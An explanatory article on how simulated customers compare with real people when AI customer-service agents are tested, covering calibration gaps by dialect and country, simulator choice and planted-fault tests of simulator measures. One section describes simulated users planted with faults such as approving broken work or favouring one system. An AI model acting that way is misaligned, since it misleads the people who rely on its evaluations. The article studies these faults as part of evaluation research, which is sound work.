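*Lost in Simulation* shows errors in opposite directions cancelling out in the average. The researchers tested GPT-4o as the service system on 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. It succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with US participants, a gap of less than five points, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.1 points. On tasks where GPT-4o never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

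The way the researchers set the difficulty levels probably exaggerates this error. They based each task's level on only five simulated runs, then used the same runs to calculate the simulated success rate. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some of the "0%" tasks probably had a true success rate above zero. With fresh simulated runs, the hardest tasks would tend to look easier, the easiest would tend to look harder, and the ECE would probably fall. This does not affect comparisons between groups of participants, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated runs.

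### Which customers a simulator resembles

Those comparisons show that the simulated customers resembled some US participants more than others. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| US participants | System's success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

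The simulated success rate of 50.0% was about right for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% versus 33.4%), although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group took part. Because dialect and race were correlated in this sample, the study cannot show how much of the gap comes from the wording of the messages.

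Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The simulated customers were a poorer match for all three groups than for young speakers of Standard American English.

The measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o as the service system succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customers and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The rates with GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking as customers fell in between. A company could therefore appear to improve its chatbot by about nine percentage points just by updating the simulated customer.

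Other tests are less sensitive to the choice of simulator. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests systems that use software tools and ask the user questions while they work. With GPT-5.5 as the system under test, the standard deviation between simulators was 2.2 points on one completion score and 1.4 on another. For the four simulators on tau-bench, it was about 4 points. Similar scores don't show that the simulators are accurate, since they could all be too helpful in the same way.

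### Why the two studies report different success rates

One study found a human success rate of 63.6% and the other 45.2% on the same benchmark, but most of the difference could come from the choice of tasks. The 18 tasks in *Lost in Simulation* cover all difficulty levels evenly, while the full benchmark has more easy ones. With GPT-4o playing both sides, the success rate was 67.8% on all the retail tasks and 50.0% on the 18. That 17.8-point drop is nearly as large as the 18.4-point difference between the human results, though nobody knows whether the human success rate would fall by the same amount.

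Other differences between the studies could also have raised or lowered the rates. The 451-person study used GPT-5.2 as its service system, which is much newer than GPT-4o, and included airline tasks. Its participants came from a general pool of US crowdworkers, while about half of the US sample in *Lost in Simulation* spoke African American Vernacular English. Zhou and colleagues also used a GPT-5 judge to remove conversations in which participants played their part carelessly, which would tend to remove some failures. When they tested this judge on 51 conversations, it rejected 15, including six that one of the researchers considered good.

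So neither 63.6% nor 45.2% is the definitive success rate on tau-bench with human users. The comparisons within each study are more useful, because each study keeps the tasks and the service system the same when people replace the simulator.

### Customers with a script

The people in both studies were also playing assigned customers. *Lost in Simulation* instructed its participants to complete every request, make nothing up, and otherwise talk as they normally would.

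This affects how to read one of that study's results. The researchers judged who was at fault in 45 failed conversations of each kind. With simulated customers, the service system was at fault in 48.9% and the customer in 40.0%. With people, the system was at fault in only 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the system's mistakes and too little on helping confused customers.

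But some of that confusion may come from the script. One task asks the participant to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, hear all the options and prices, choose the most expensive, and then exchange a garden hose for the type in another order. A participant could easily forget the hose, though someone who had actually bought the wrong one would be less likely to. But the script also removes difficulties that real customers often have, such as not knowing what they want or having the wrong order in front of them. The human results are a better guide than the simulated ones, but a shop would still learn more from its own customers.

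This problem also occurs outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap. As a first step towards closing the gap, the paper combined pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour.

### Trying to fix the simulator with a prompt

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated customers less polite and less forthcoming by changing the prompt. On 50 tasks, they instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

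| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns trying a different approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Turns containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| ECE | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| Similarity index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

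The customer became less polite and slower to share information, as intended, but it also became too uncertain, showed no more emotion than before, and was a worse guide to the system's success. Zhou and colleagues call this a small initial experiment and don't conclude that prompting can never work. The experiment does show that a developer who corrects the most obvious fault needs to measure everything else again.

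*Lost in Simulation* reports similar trouble with a simpler change. Telling GPT-4o to limit its polite phrases lowered the ECE by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customers local names and home cities lowered the ECE by 7.9 points for India and raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. Some of these changes in ECE may be noise, since the difficulty levels again came from only five runs per task.

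### Testing the measures with planted faults

A simulated customer can score well on a similarity index and still have serious faults. For example, it could be as terse and bad-tempered as the shop's real customers but ask for a new kettle when its instructions say to ask for a refund. Measures that compare average behaviour would not detect this error.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (November 2026) tested such measures in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They took real sessions in which people had worked with AI systems on things like web apps and games, and replayed them with a simulated user. In some replays, they gave the simulated user one of ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping early or approving broken work. A good measure should score these replays lower than normal ones.

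Sets of measures from three earlier studies detected six, five and six of the ten faults. All three missed a simulated user that favoured one system, although this fault changed how the systems ranked. Their combined scores were higher for users that approved broken work, perhaps because a user who accepts everything can look natural and cooperative.

The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had chosen those faults themselves. They also counted a fault as detected if any one measure in a set fell reliably, which favored sets with more measures. A fairer test would use faults planted by another team.

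They then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator whose ranking of the systems came closest to a reference ranking was not the one that behaved most like real users. A shop might therefore need one simulated customer to choose between two chatbots and another to find its chatbot's weak points.

### Confirming a ranking with fewer people

Developers will keep using simulated customers because they are so cheap. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a company that tested its chat system in 108 simulated conversations before a release, for $0.17 in total. A model judged that the simulated users achieved their goals in 77% of them. The conversations exposed failures that testing with single questions missed. In one, the system correctly said which option had the highest score, but when the user asked it to apply that option, it replied that the user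 could do this in the settings. The quality of single answers was almost uncorrelated with the quality of whole conversations (correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.14).

A company can use such a test to detect when a new release is worse than the last one. Because simulated users held the conversations and a model scored them, the result doesn't show that 77% of real users would succeed.

In the 451-person study, Zhou and colleagues propose a compromise. Developers would compare many systems using simulators, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. They would report whether the ranking of the systems and the main conclusions stayed the same.

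There is good reason to doubt that simulated customers make every system look better by the same amount, and if they don't, the ranking may not hold with real customers. Suppose one chatbot succeeds with 78% of simulated customers and another with 74%, but the second is better at getting missing details out of people who type three words at a time. The second might well succeed more often with real customers. Neither human study can show how often such reversals happen, because each had people talk to only one service system.

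The smaller sample may also need to be larger than expected. If two chatbots' true success rates are 80% and 60%, a shop needs about 80 human conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates are 70% and 60%, it needs about 350 with each. Having people try the same tasks with both chatbots would reduce these numbers somewhat.
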